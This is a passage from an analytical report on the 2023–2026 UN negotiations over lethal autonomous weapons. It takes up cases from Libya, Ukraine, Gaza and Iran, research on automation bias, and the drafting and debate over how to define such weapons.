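A state that already obeys the law gives up nothing by accepting the ICRC proposals that restate it, and gains clearer rules. Opponents can fairly ask why they should accept proposals that go further, such as the ban on targeting people. The ICRC says that it is difficult to envisage realistic situations in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is a strong claim, but weaker than saying that every use is illegal. The ban therefore depends on ethics and caution as well as on existing law, and a government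 that rejects the ethical argument is unlikely to be persuaded by the legal one.

### What the group agreed in 2023

In May 2023 the governmental experts adopted a report by consensus. They agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and that control over the weapons is needed to uphold that law. They also agreed that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation, and should train the operators.

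These measures are close to the ICRC's restrictions on targets, time, area and scale, and they go well beyond the eleven principles of 2019, which listed no limits on how a state may use such a weapon. But they apply only "when necessary", so each government decides whether its own weapon needs them. The experts did not adopt a ban on weapons that target people or a rule confining other autonomous weapons to places without civilians, both of which would have restricted armed forces far more.

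Later that year the president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude negotiations on binding rules by 2026. The group agreed on a text in 2026, but governments have not yet settled whether it will be binding.

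## 2020–2026: weapons in use and the limits of human approval

The limits the governmental experts agreed on in 2023 concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person. By then, armed forces had used systems that were hard to classify in those terms. In Libya, a UN panel knew which drone one side had flown, but not whether anyone was controlling it. In Ukraine, drones finish attacks by themselves on targets that an operator has picked. In Gaza and Iran, software helped choose the targets and people approved the strikes, but accounts differ on how carefully anyone checked the targets.

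### Libya: a known drone in an unknown mode

In the spring of 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors an arms embargo for the Security Council, reported that uncrewed combat aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

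The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or its software can steer it using camera images. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, has claimed that on-board machine learning lets the drone attack vehicles and people, according to Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website. After the Panel's report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

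The Panel did not go as far as several news outlets, which suggested that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. It gave no date, place or number of deaths for any Kargu-2 attack, and a weapon that can attack without a data link may still have one. The Panel also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" their targets, which is equally consistent with an operator controlling them.

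Experts disagreed about whether the paragraph described autonomous use. Rešlová reprints an article from The Verge in which the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn said that the Panel "heavily implies" it. Jack McDonald of King's College London answered that the Kargu-2 was open to such use, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the government's side had also fired howitzers and long-range missiles, so it was hard to say which weapon had caused which casualties. Kallenborn acknowledged that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

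The ICRC's definition classifies a weapon by what it can do, so if the Kargu-2 has an autonomous mode, it is an autonomous weapon regardless of how it was used in Libya. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used" against people would also cover it, and an inspector with a captured drone and its manual could probably establish that. A rule limiting how long or where a commander may run the autonomous mode is much harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a camera and a processor in the wreckage, but probably not the setting the operator chose, and the side that launched the drone holds any recordings. This is less of a problem for the Israeli Harpy, which is also on the Panel's list of arms delivered to the government's side, because it normally searches for radars by itself.

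Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, wrote in Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that he thought the debate about a first robot killing was misguided. He thought the important question was whether the drone's users complied with the law, which they could do without supervising it if they sent it only where they expected no civilians. But he also saw a problem with using it against retreating troops if, like the swarms that worry the ICRC, it cannot recognise people who are wounded or trying to surrender. Whether someone was supervising the drone therefore does matter, because that person might have noticed a soldier trying to surrender.

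### Ukraine: after the operator picks the target

Both sides in Ukraine attack with cheap drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming can cut the radio link, and so can hills and trees as the drone descends towards its target. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link then fails.

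Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would let a unit use one or two drones where it had needed eight or nine. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but the size of the gain explains why armies want the technology.

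Under the functional test, these drones are not autonomous weapons because a person chooses the target, as a pilot does when locking a missile on to an aircraft. The person may be unable to call the drone off in the last seconds, but most shells and bullets cannot be called off either.

Small changes to the software can make the answer less clear. If the marked truck drives behind a barn, three similar trucks come out on the other side, and the drone picks one and attacks it, the machine has arguably selected the target. A drone that started searching for any vehicle once its radio link failed would plainly meet the ICRC's definition. In 2023, the Pentagon dropped its explicit rule against such behavior.

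For now, the software's weaknesses are a practical reason to leave the choice of targets to people. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This reason is likely to weaken as recognition software improves, and an army that is losing pilots may adopt automatic targeting before the software is very good.

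### Gaza: a list of suspects

Some military software chooses people or buildings as possible targets without controlling a weapon. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI to choose targets told +972 Magazine and Local Call that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes, for possible air strikes (Abraham 2024, *'Lavender'*).

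Fortune (2024), which summarised the investigation but could not verify it, reported that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a militant's supposed characteristics they shared. Ynetnews, drawing on the same officers' accounts, reported that intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that it was 90% accurate, and that the army then approved its wide use.

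The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description. The reply they published to the Guardian differs from the officers' account on almost every relevant point.

| Question | Officers' account | Army's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is Lavender? | A program that marks people as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Does software identify militants? | Yes, with errors in about 10% of cases | No, and the army uses no AI system that tries to predict who is a terrorist |
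| How did people check a name? | One officer spent about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| What did approval mean? | Often a "rubber stamp" | An individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm |

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army gives access to its systems. The two accounts can both be partly true, since the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Tired officers under pressure to produce more targets may not have obeyed an order to examine each one independently. But the two sides contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes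 that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

If the officers' figures are right, an error rate of 10% in a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people should not have been on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer working 40 hours a week could have cleared the whole list in about five weeks. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but it would pass every man on the list, including those with no connection to any armed group. These numbers do not show how many people the army attacked because of Lavender, and the error rate in the sample may not hold for the whole list.

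Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and rough approximations. It concluded that their use risks violating the laws of war, particularly the rule of distinction. An attentive reviewer could correct some of these errors, but only by consulting information from outside the tool.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

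The United States used targeting software on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one program. According to Military Times, it classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

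*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

Outsiders know less about what each part of the software did. Military Times reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model, ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the targeting system, because it is one component of a larger program that grew out of a 2010s video-analysis project. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) still found it unclear exactly how US forces were using Maven.

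On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. In Bloomberg's account, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

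Military records still listed the site of the Minab school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The order for an overwhelming assault left less time to check targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that Maven then recommended the site for attack and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed it. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

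Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Former military officials made much the same argument in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. This defence has some force. In 1999 intelligence staff put the wrong building on a target list without any help from AI, and American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

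But the defence does not cover everything the officials described. If staff expected the software to catch bad data, and its maker says it was never meant to, then nobody was checking for it. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir later built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

The functional test explains almost nothing about the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that people keep the final authority over what to attack, and no published evidence contradicts him. People had approved the site that the Tomahawks flew to. The mistake came long before launch, in the stages of finding and fixing the target, which Ekelhof had told governments to examine. By 23 October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation, although a UN mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that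 the strike was a war crime.

Faster targeting can increase the number of mistaken strikes even when the error rate falls. Suppose an air force strikes 100 targets a day and 4% are mistakes, and new software then lets it strike 1,000 a day with 1% mistakes. Mistaken strikes rise from four a day to ten. These percentages are invented, since nobody has published real ones for Iran. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of early American use of Maven in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm and reported that harm rose after its introduction. The timing alone does not prove that the software caused the rise.

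### Do people defer to machines?

The case against relying on a person's approval depends on how people behave when a computer advises them. The best-known military examples come from the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The jet did not answer the electronic query used to distinguish friends from enemies. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired and killed the jet's two airmen. Britain's defence ministry later found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the crew had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

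On 2 April another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that the crew had left the system in its automatic firing mode, so it launched when they brought the launchers to readiness. A person had approved the earlier shot but did not specifically approve this one, so a rule requiring a human decision would have treated the two cases differently, although the computer made the same kind of error in both. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

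Laboratory experiments are useful because accidents do not show how people would have decided without the computer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer that warned them of problems and told them what to do. It was usually right, but only the gauges were always right.

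When the computer failed to mention a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. They had the information to avoid these errors but relied on the computer instead, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

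In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, professional airline pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, although the engine's other instruments looked normal. Their mistakes were similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake and can be expected to take less care than an officer approving a strike.

People can also trust machines too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training can help, though a public survey is weak evidence of how officers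 would behave in a military headquarters on the first night of a war. None of these studies measures how often officers accept a wrong target from software like Lavender or Maven. But they make the officers' account of Lavender plausible, and they give reason not to assume that a person's approval will catch the software's errors.

To find out whether human review catches errors, someone has to plant known errors among the recommendations, or investigate afterwards, and count how many the reviewers caught. The rejection rate alone is not enough. If software recommends 100 targets, of which ten are wrong, a reviewer who rejects ten at random will, on average, remove one wrong target and nine correct ones. The army would record a 10 percent rejection rate, but nine of the ten wrong targets would still be approved.

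### A separate problem or a wider definition?

Lavender and Maven fall outside the ICRC's definition because neither applies force, and because a person decides between the recommendation and the attack. Under that definition, pressing "approve" after 20 seconds counts as human intervention. This can be very close to full autonomy. Semafor reports that Maven lets staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping within a single program. If such a program could also launch the weapon, removing one click would make it an autonomous weapon, and the civilians attacked might not notice any difference.

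The ICRC treats decision support separately from autonomous weapons, and its *Frequently asked questions* lists people's over-reliance on the output among the risks of decision support. The distinction is justified because an officer approving a name or a building, unlike the user of an autonomous weapon, knows what the strike is meant to hit and can refuse. The two also need different remedies. Limits on a munition's running time and search area would not fix a stale database, which calls for current intelligence, enough time for review and access to the evidence behind a recommendation.

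A definition widened to include any software that recommends targets would also cover much ordinary intelligence work, from radar displays to programs that sort satellite photographs. That would give every state with a modern military headquarters a reason to block the text, which any one of them could do under the consensus rule.

A narrower change would keep the definition's wording but not count a nominal approval as human intervention. Human Rights Watch had already treated nominal supervision this way in *Losing Humanity*, and the EU's highest court has taken a comparable view of credit scores on which lenders rely heavily. On this reading, a strike that followed a 20-second check of a name flagged by Lavender might count as autonomous. This captures what is troubling about the officers' account, but it is a poor way to define a weapon. The same software and bomb would count as autonomous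 or not depending on how attentive the reviewer was, so no inspector could classify them in advance.

The ICRC's approach is therefore better for a treaty on weapons, provided that governments also deal with inadequate human review. When more information is available, a glance to confirm that someone is male is very hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets. But existing law does not say how long a review should last, what the reviewer must see or what records an army must keep. The Geneva group's mandate covers weapons, so the group is unlikely to supply those rules. It also faced outside pressure to look further. As the talks resumed in March, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that concern was growing over AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, many of which a text limited to attacks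 without human intervention would not cover.

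## 2023–2026: drafting the words "identify, select and engage"

Between 2024 and 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts several times rewrote the short paragraph that would determine how many weapons a UN text on autonomous weapons covered. In May 2023 the group had agreed on limits for these weapons but not on a definition of them, so an army could have avoided the limits by calling its munition "automated". That November the parties to the convention asked the group to draft elements of an instrument and to report to the review conference of 2026.

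The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text" at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. According to a United Nations transcript, he later told a preparatory committee that the group had spent 30 days on the task in formal meetings and had also held many informal ones. The group calls its description of LAWS a characterization, which commits governments to less than a legal definition would.

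### Two years of drafts

The chair divided the rolling text into boxes, and the first box described the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from 26 November 2024, an update from May 2025, and two revisions of the first box from consecutive days in September 2025. The chair had also written a background paper that covered the critical functions and human control together. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations discussed new wording on the critical functions from the ICRC on the last day of the September session. The ICRC had brought the term to the talks eleven years earlier.

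On the same day, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. They evidently thought the remaining disputes about the description could wait for the negotiations.

By 18 December 2025 the group had provisional consensus on a description of LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons, or a single weapon, with other technical parts, which together "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no person intervenes. The consensus was weak because the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was, and because square brackets still surrounded an opening phrase that tied the description to the scope of the convention.

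The word "combination" matters for weapons whose parts are in different places. A radar on a hill, a computer in a truck and a launcher in a wood can form one weapon system, although none of them could find and attack a target alone. It could also cover a group of drones that share information and pass tasks between them. Heather Roff had told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that any test applied machine by machine would miss such groups. But "functionally integrated" is vague, and Israel worried that it could cover too much.

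### What "and" does

The December text joins its three verbs with "and", so a weapon must perform all three functions to fall under it. The table compares this with two other ways of joining them. "Identify" here means recognising that an object matches a stored description, and "select" means choosing the object to attack.

| Weapon | Machine identifies | Machine selects | Machine engages | Identify, select *and* engage | Identify *or* select, *and* engage | Identify, select *or* engage |
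| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piloted drone whose software outlines vehicles on the screen | Yes | No | No | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Air-defence system that picks the most dangerous missile and waits for the crew to fire | Yes | Yes | No | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Drone that finishes its dive on a truck the pilot marked, after losing the radio link | No | No | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
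| Munition that searches for one particular truck by its licence plate | Yes | No | Yes | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Munition that searches an area for any radar of a certain type | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |

With "or" throughout, the text would cover almost every modern weapon with a sensor, and governments would never have agreed to it. The middle version adds only the munition that searches for one particular truck. A person has chosen the target, but the munition might mistake another truck for it, so there is a reasonable case for including it.

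The word "and" weakens the text because a government can take a weapon out of its scope by giving a person one of the three tasks. If an operator has to tap the screen to confirm that a vehicle is a truck, someone could argue that a person did the identifying, even if the operator taps every time without looking. The text would then exclude the weapon because of the same sort of nominal approval that Israeli officers described with Lavender.

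### Two meanings of "identify"

The table also depends on what "identify" means. A munition identifies a radar when it matches a signal to one in its library. But an intelligence officer might also say she identified a new type of radar as a threat and added its signal to the library. In her sense, identifying means drawing up the target profile.

If "identify" has the officer's meaning and the text requires all three functions, the last row of the table changes to "not covered", because people compiled the munition's library. The Phalanx and the sea mine would be excluded for the same reason. The text would cover only weapons that write or alter their own profiles, which the ICRC thinks are probably illegal already. Its effect would be much the same as that of China's 2018 description, which covered hardly any weapon that an army would want.

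Under the middle version in the table, the definition would still cover the munition even with this second meaning of "identify", because the munition selects and engages. The choice of "and" therefore made the meaning of "identify" much more important.

Machine learning makes the officer's meaning hard to apply anyway. Engineers may train software on thousands of photographs of tanks, from which it learns the features that distinguish a tank. People chose and labelled the photographs but did not choose the features, so it is unclear whether they or the software drew up the profile. A definition that depended on this would treat two munitions differently because their makers had built the recognition software differently, even if both flew over the same field and hit the same vehicles.

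### The final week

The chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July 2026 and further suggestions on paragraph 25, the characterization, on 31 August, according to UNODA's (2026) list of documents. He proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with "operate together" and "can identify" with "to identify", and adding that the system engages its target "with lethal force". An exception covered weapons whose users had already determined a specific target or group of targets, and he proposed requiring them to determine "the moment of engagement" as well.

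Delegations argued over these changes on 1 September. The United Nations (2026) transcript of that meeting is unofficial and was made by speech-recognition software, so some quotations may be slightly inaccurate. The table gives the positions of states that spoke or whose proposals others discussed.

| Dispute | Position | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "With lethal force" | Supported it | Greece, Israel, Japan; Germany, if the rest of the paragraph stayed balanced |
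| | Preferred plain "force", or no such phrase | Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Norway |
| "Can" or "to" | Preferred "can" | Belgium, Britain, Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa; Japan could support it |
| | Preferred "to" | Israel |
| Extra condition in the exception | "Circumstances of engagement" | Britain, Canada, Denmark, Norway, South Africa; Germany leaned that way |
| | "Timing of attack" | United States, Japan |
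| | Take "anticipated circumstances" into account | Singapore, South Korea |
| | No extra condition | Israel; China, unless the condition was optional |

Belgium objected that the phrase "with lethal force" added a criterion that would exclude some weapons, such as cyber weapons and those designed to injure rather than kill. It had already regarded the word "lethal" in the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a major concession. Denmark pointed out that the law on means and methods of warfare has no criterion of lethality. Supporters replied that the phrase would not limit the text to weapons that cause deaths, because another part of the paragraph, 25(b), covers uses in which nobody dies. Japan thought that the two parts together made this clear. If so, the phrase changed little, which makes the Swiss proposal to keep only "with force" understandable.

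The distinction matters for some weapons. A jamming drone that finds enemy radios and disables them would perform the three functions without being able to kill anyone directly. It could still cause great harm if it chose an ambulance service's radio. The ICRC's 2016 definition would probably cover it, because "attack" there includes neutralizing a target, but a text limited to lethal force might not.

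The word "can" describes what a weapon is able to do, while "to" suggests what its parts are for. Israel liked "to" because it linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. But if a manufacturer sells a remote-controlled drone with a search mode it describes as a backup, it could argue under "to" that the drone's components work together to carry out a pilot's commands. Under "can", the search mode is enough for the drone to meet the definition. "Can" is the better wording for inspectors, who can test what a drone does but have to rely on the maker's word about its purpose.

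**Moment or circumstances.** The dispute about timing was the most confusing because it concerned an extra condition on an exception. Adding the condition makes the exception harder to use, so the text covers more weapons. Norway agreed with Brazil that determining a specific target should not be enough to exclude a weapon.

Suppose staff send a munition after one truck, identified by its licence plate, and give it three days to find the truck. On the third day it finds the truck parked outside a school and attacks. People chose the target, but nobody considered a strike at that time and place. The characterization would not cover this weapon without the extra condition about timing or circumstances. With it, the weapon would probably be covered, and the rules on duration, area and human judgement would apply.

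Israel objected that whoever determines the target has already made the critical judgement, so the exact moment is secondary. This is a reasonable account of who chose the truck, but it fits less well with the rule of proportionality, which depends on who is near the truck when the munition arrives.

China objected for a different reason. Its delegate said that weapons set off by the target have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. He thought the condition would cause many weapons that are not autonomous to be counted as autonomous. But a mine that attacks any passing ship has no specific target, so it would not meet the exception even without the condition. China's objection holds only for passive weapons that wait for one particular target, and the ICRC would in any case call many sea mines autonomous.

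Singapore raised the best practical objection. A commander can set limits on a mission but cannot determine the weather or the enemy's actions, so nobody could satisfy a requirement to "determine" the circumstances. Singapore suggested that personnel instead take the anticipated circumstances into account. People can do that, though it is also easier to claim afterwards that they did. Belgium feared that any added wording might exclude more weapons, which seems to get the logic backwards.

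### Paragraph 25 on 4 September

On the last day the chair read out the understandings on which the group had worked, so that they would be on record before it adopted the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he made these points:

- The paragraph describes what a system "is capable of" doing, and these words govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement.
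- The purpose for which someone designed a system, and its primary function, do not matter. The group had considered proposals in those terms and had not adopted them.
- Subparagraph (b) concerns the weapon's effects, and delegates should read it together with the opening sentence as a package.
- People may set a category or class of targets, or a list of characteristics, and the system still counts if it determines for itself which objects within the class to identify, select and engage.
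- A weapon falls outside only if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". A particular formation that they have identified is such a group, and a class of targets is not.

Türkiye added that subparagraph (c) makes the characterization descriptive and leaves future understandings open. The group adopted its report by consensus that night.

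The words "is capable of" resolved the dispute over "can" and "to" in favour of "can". The phrase "manner of engagement" probably refers to the dispute about lethal force. If so, a weapon that could kill meets the definition even if its users send it against an unattended radar.

The chair's remark about classes also rules out the officer's meaning of "identify". If a system can identify objects within a class that people have already set, identifying must mean recognising them. Under this reading, the text covers the Harpy, the ship's gun and the sea mine, all of which the 2018 descriptions from China and Germany had left out.

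The exception also covers people far from the weapon, because it mentions those who plan and decide upon an attack as well as those who carry it out. The text therefore does not cover the bombs of Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, because other people chose the compound. This wording avoids the mistake, which she had criticised, of considering only the person nearest the weapon.

The exception works much like the category of semi-autonomous weapons in the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), and the chair's position on classes of targets matches the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The United States had opposed having any definition in the talks, but the limits of the resulting definition closely resemble its own.

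But this combines a test of what a weapon can do with a test of how people use it. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the group, gives the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. American policy classes the missile as semi-autonomous if the operator picks a specific tank, but it could count as autonomous if the operator fires it to loiter over an area and find one. Paragraph 25 gives the same two results.

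Some rules, such as those on legal reviews, apply before any attack. Nobody can have determined a target for a missile still in a factory, so the exception cannot yet apply. On the most natural reading, the missile is a LAWS at that stage because it is capable of the three functions, though it may stop being one for a particular strike. This reading is useful for reviewers, who would have to examine the search mode before anyone used it, but less useful for investigators after a strike, who would need to know which mode the operator chose, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed.

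The chair's statement does not settle whether a drone that needs a software update before it can search by itself counts as capable of searching. An army could install the update in minutes on the day it wanted to use it.

The legal status of the understandings is also uncertain. They are remarks the chair made in a formal session, where no delegation objected to them. If the text becomes a protocol, lawyers could use them, like other records of treaty negotiations, as a secondary guide to unclear words. The text does not yet bind anyone, which made it easier for governments to accept a characterization that covers weapons they own.

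### One convoy and three fighters

On 1 September, when the draft read "individual group of targets", Norway's delegate tested the exception with two cases. The first was a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Because the tanks are together in place and time, they form one group with a clear identity, and the exception applies even though nobody has singled out each tank. In the second case, the operator has determined three targets, all enemy combatants, in different parts of the battlefield. On Norway's reading, the text still covers a weapon sent after all three, because they share only the trait of being enemy combatants.

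The result looks strange at first because staff may have studied A, B and C for weeks, while nobody may have looked closely at the fifth vehicle in the convoy, which could be a civilian truck that joined the road. If the purpose were to check how carefully people had chosen each target, the exception would fit the three fighters better than the convoy.

The cases differ in how much is left to the machine. The convoy is in one place, and an officer watching it on video can see the road and what is beside it. To attack three scattered people, a munition must search three places at different times, with different bystanders at each. If it has only one warhead, it also selects which of the three to kill. Norway's distinction therefore makes sense, but mainly because of the circumstances of the attack, which is why Norway wanted the exception to include those circumstances.

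An army could get around this reading by sending three munitions, each after a different fighter. Each munition would then have a specific target and fall outside the text, although the three fighters would face the same danger.

The chair's later statement is consistent with Norway's position on the convoy, since personnel have identified that formation. It is less clear on A, B and C. He described a specific group as one that the personnel "have themselves determined", and a list of three names could meet that description. Two governments could read the same record and classify the same munition differently.

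### Dividing the work of selection

These cases are hard because the question "who selected the target?" implies that somebody did so at one moment. On Sari's account, selection is a gradual narrowing of candidates, so it is more useful to ask how the operator and the system divide the work. The table shows this division for the Harpy and the HARM, the two anti-radar weapons that Scharre and Horowitz had compared.

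| Question | Munition searching an area (Harpy) | Missile fired at a known radar (HARM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are enemy air defences worth attacking? | Commander | Commander |
| Which types of radar are targets? | Staff | Staff |
| Where may the attack happen, and for how long? | Staff | Crew and staff |
| Is this object a radar of that type? | Machine | Crew, with the help of sensors |
| Which radar will be hit? | Machine | Crew |
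| Are civilians near it at that moment? | Nobody, unless someone is watching | Crew, so far as they can tell at launch |

The last row is the most informative. In the left-hand column, the machine cannot make the judgement about civilians, so the attack goes ahead without one unless staff have made sure beforehand that no civilians will be in the area. A definition based on three verbs does not show this, because none of the verbs covers checking for civilians.

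The same table would work for software that recommends targets, although that software falls outside paragraph 25.

A division of labour has a disadvantage as a legal definition, though, because it produces a list for each attack, and governments need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. Paragraph 25 is a compromise, giving a yes or no answer that depends partly on what people determined. The fuller list would be better for setting limits on the weapons that the paragraph covers, since it shows which judgements need a person.

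### What the rest of the text contains

The other paragraphs rely on this characterization. They restate the law of war, prohibit some uses, require control and human judgement, list ways to reduce risk, and deal with responsibility. In its August paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) called the characterization "workable and principled" and warned states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. The paper's summary went beyond the draft, asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting the others to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

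The chair was moving in the other direction to keep every delegation's support. When he presented a revised report on 3 September, he said, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, that he had removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. The earlier draft would also have had states ensure an understanding of these weapons, while the new one has them ensure only that the weapons *can* be understood. An army might meet the new wording by providing a good manual, even if its officers never read it.

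Switzerland called the resulting text a "possible landing zone" and the minimum it could accept. Austria said much the same, and South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood. Armenia regretted that the text had no rule on transferring the technology to other countries. France and Portugal pointed out that the delegations were not negotiating a treaty, and saw this as a reason to be flexible.

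Türkiye went furthest in limiting what it had agreed to. Before adoption, it declared that "must" in the text reflects only each state's existing duties, that control and human judgement are not new legal standards, and that the work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. It also read one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand, including for self-protection. On that reading, a defence gun in automatic mode needs no further approval for each shot, which is how such guns already work.

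The Dutch foreign minister announced the consensus on 5 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public and that campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. The preparatory committee took this up the following week. Russia welcomed the report but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control. Austria answered that more discussion would not settle any issue left open in the last week. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and asked for a mandate to negotiate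 a protocol.

Austria had considerable support. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, up from 42 the previous September. Sixty-six of them were parties to the convention, a little over half of its 128 members. The UN General Assembly had also called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

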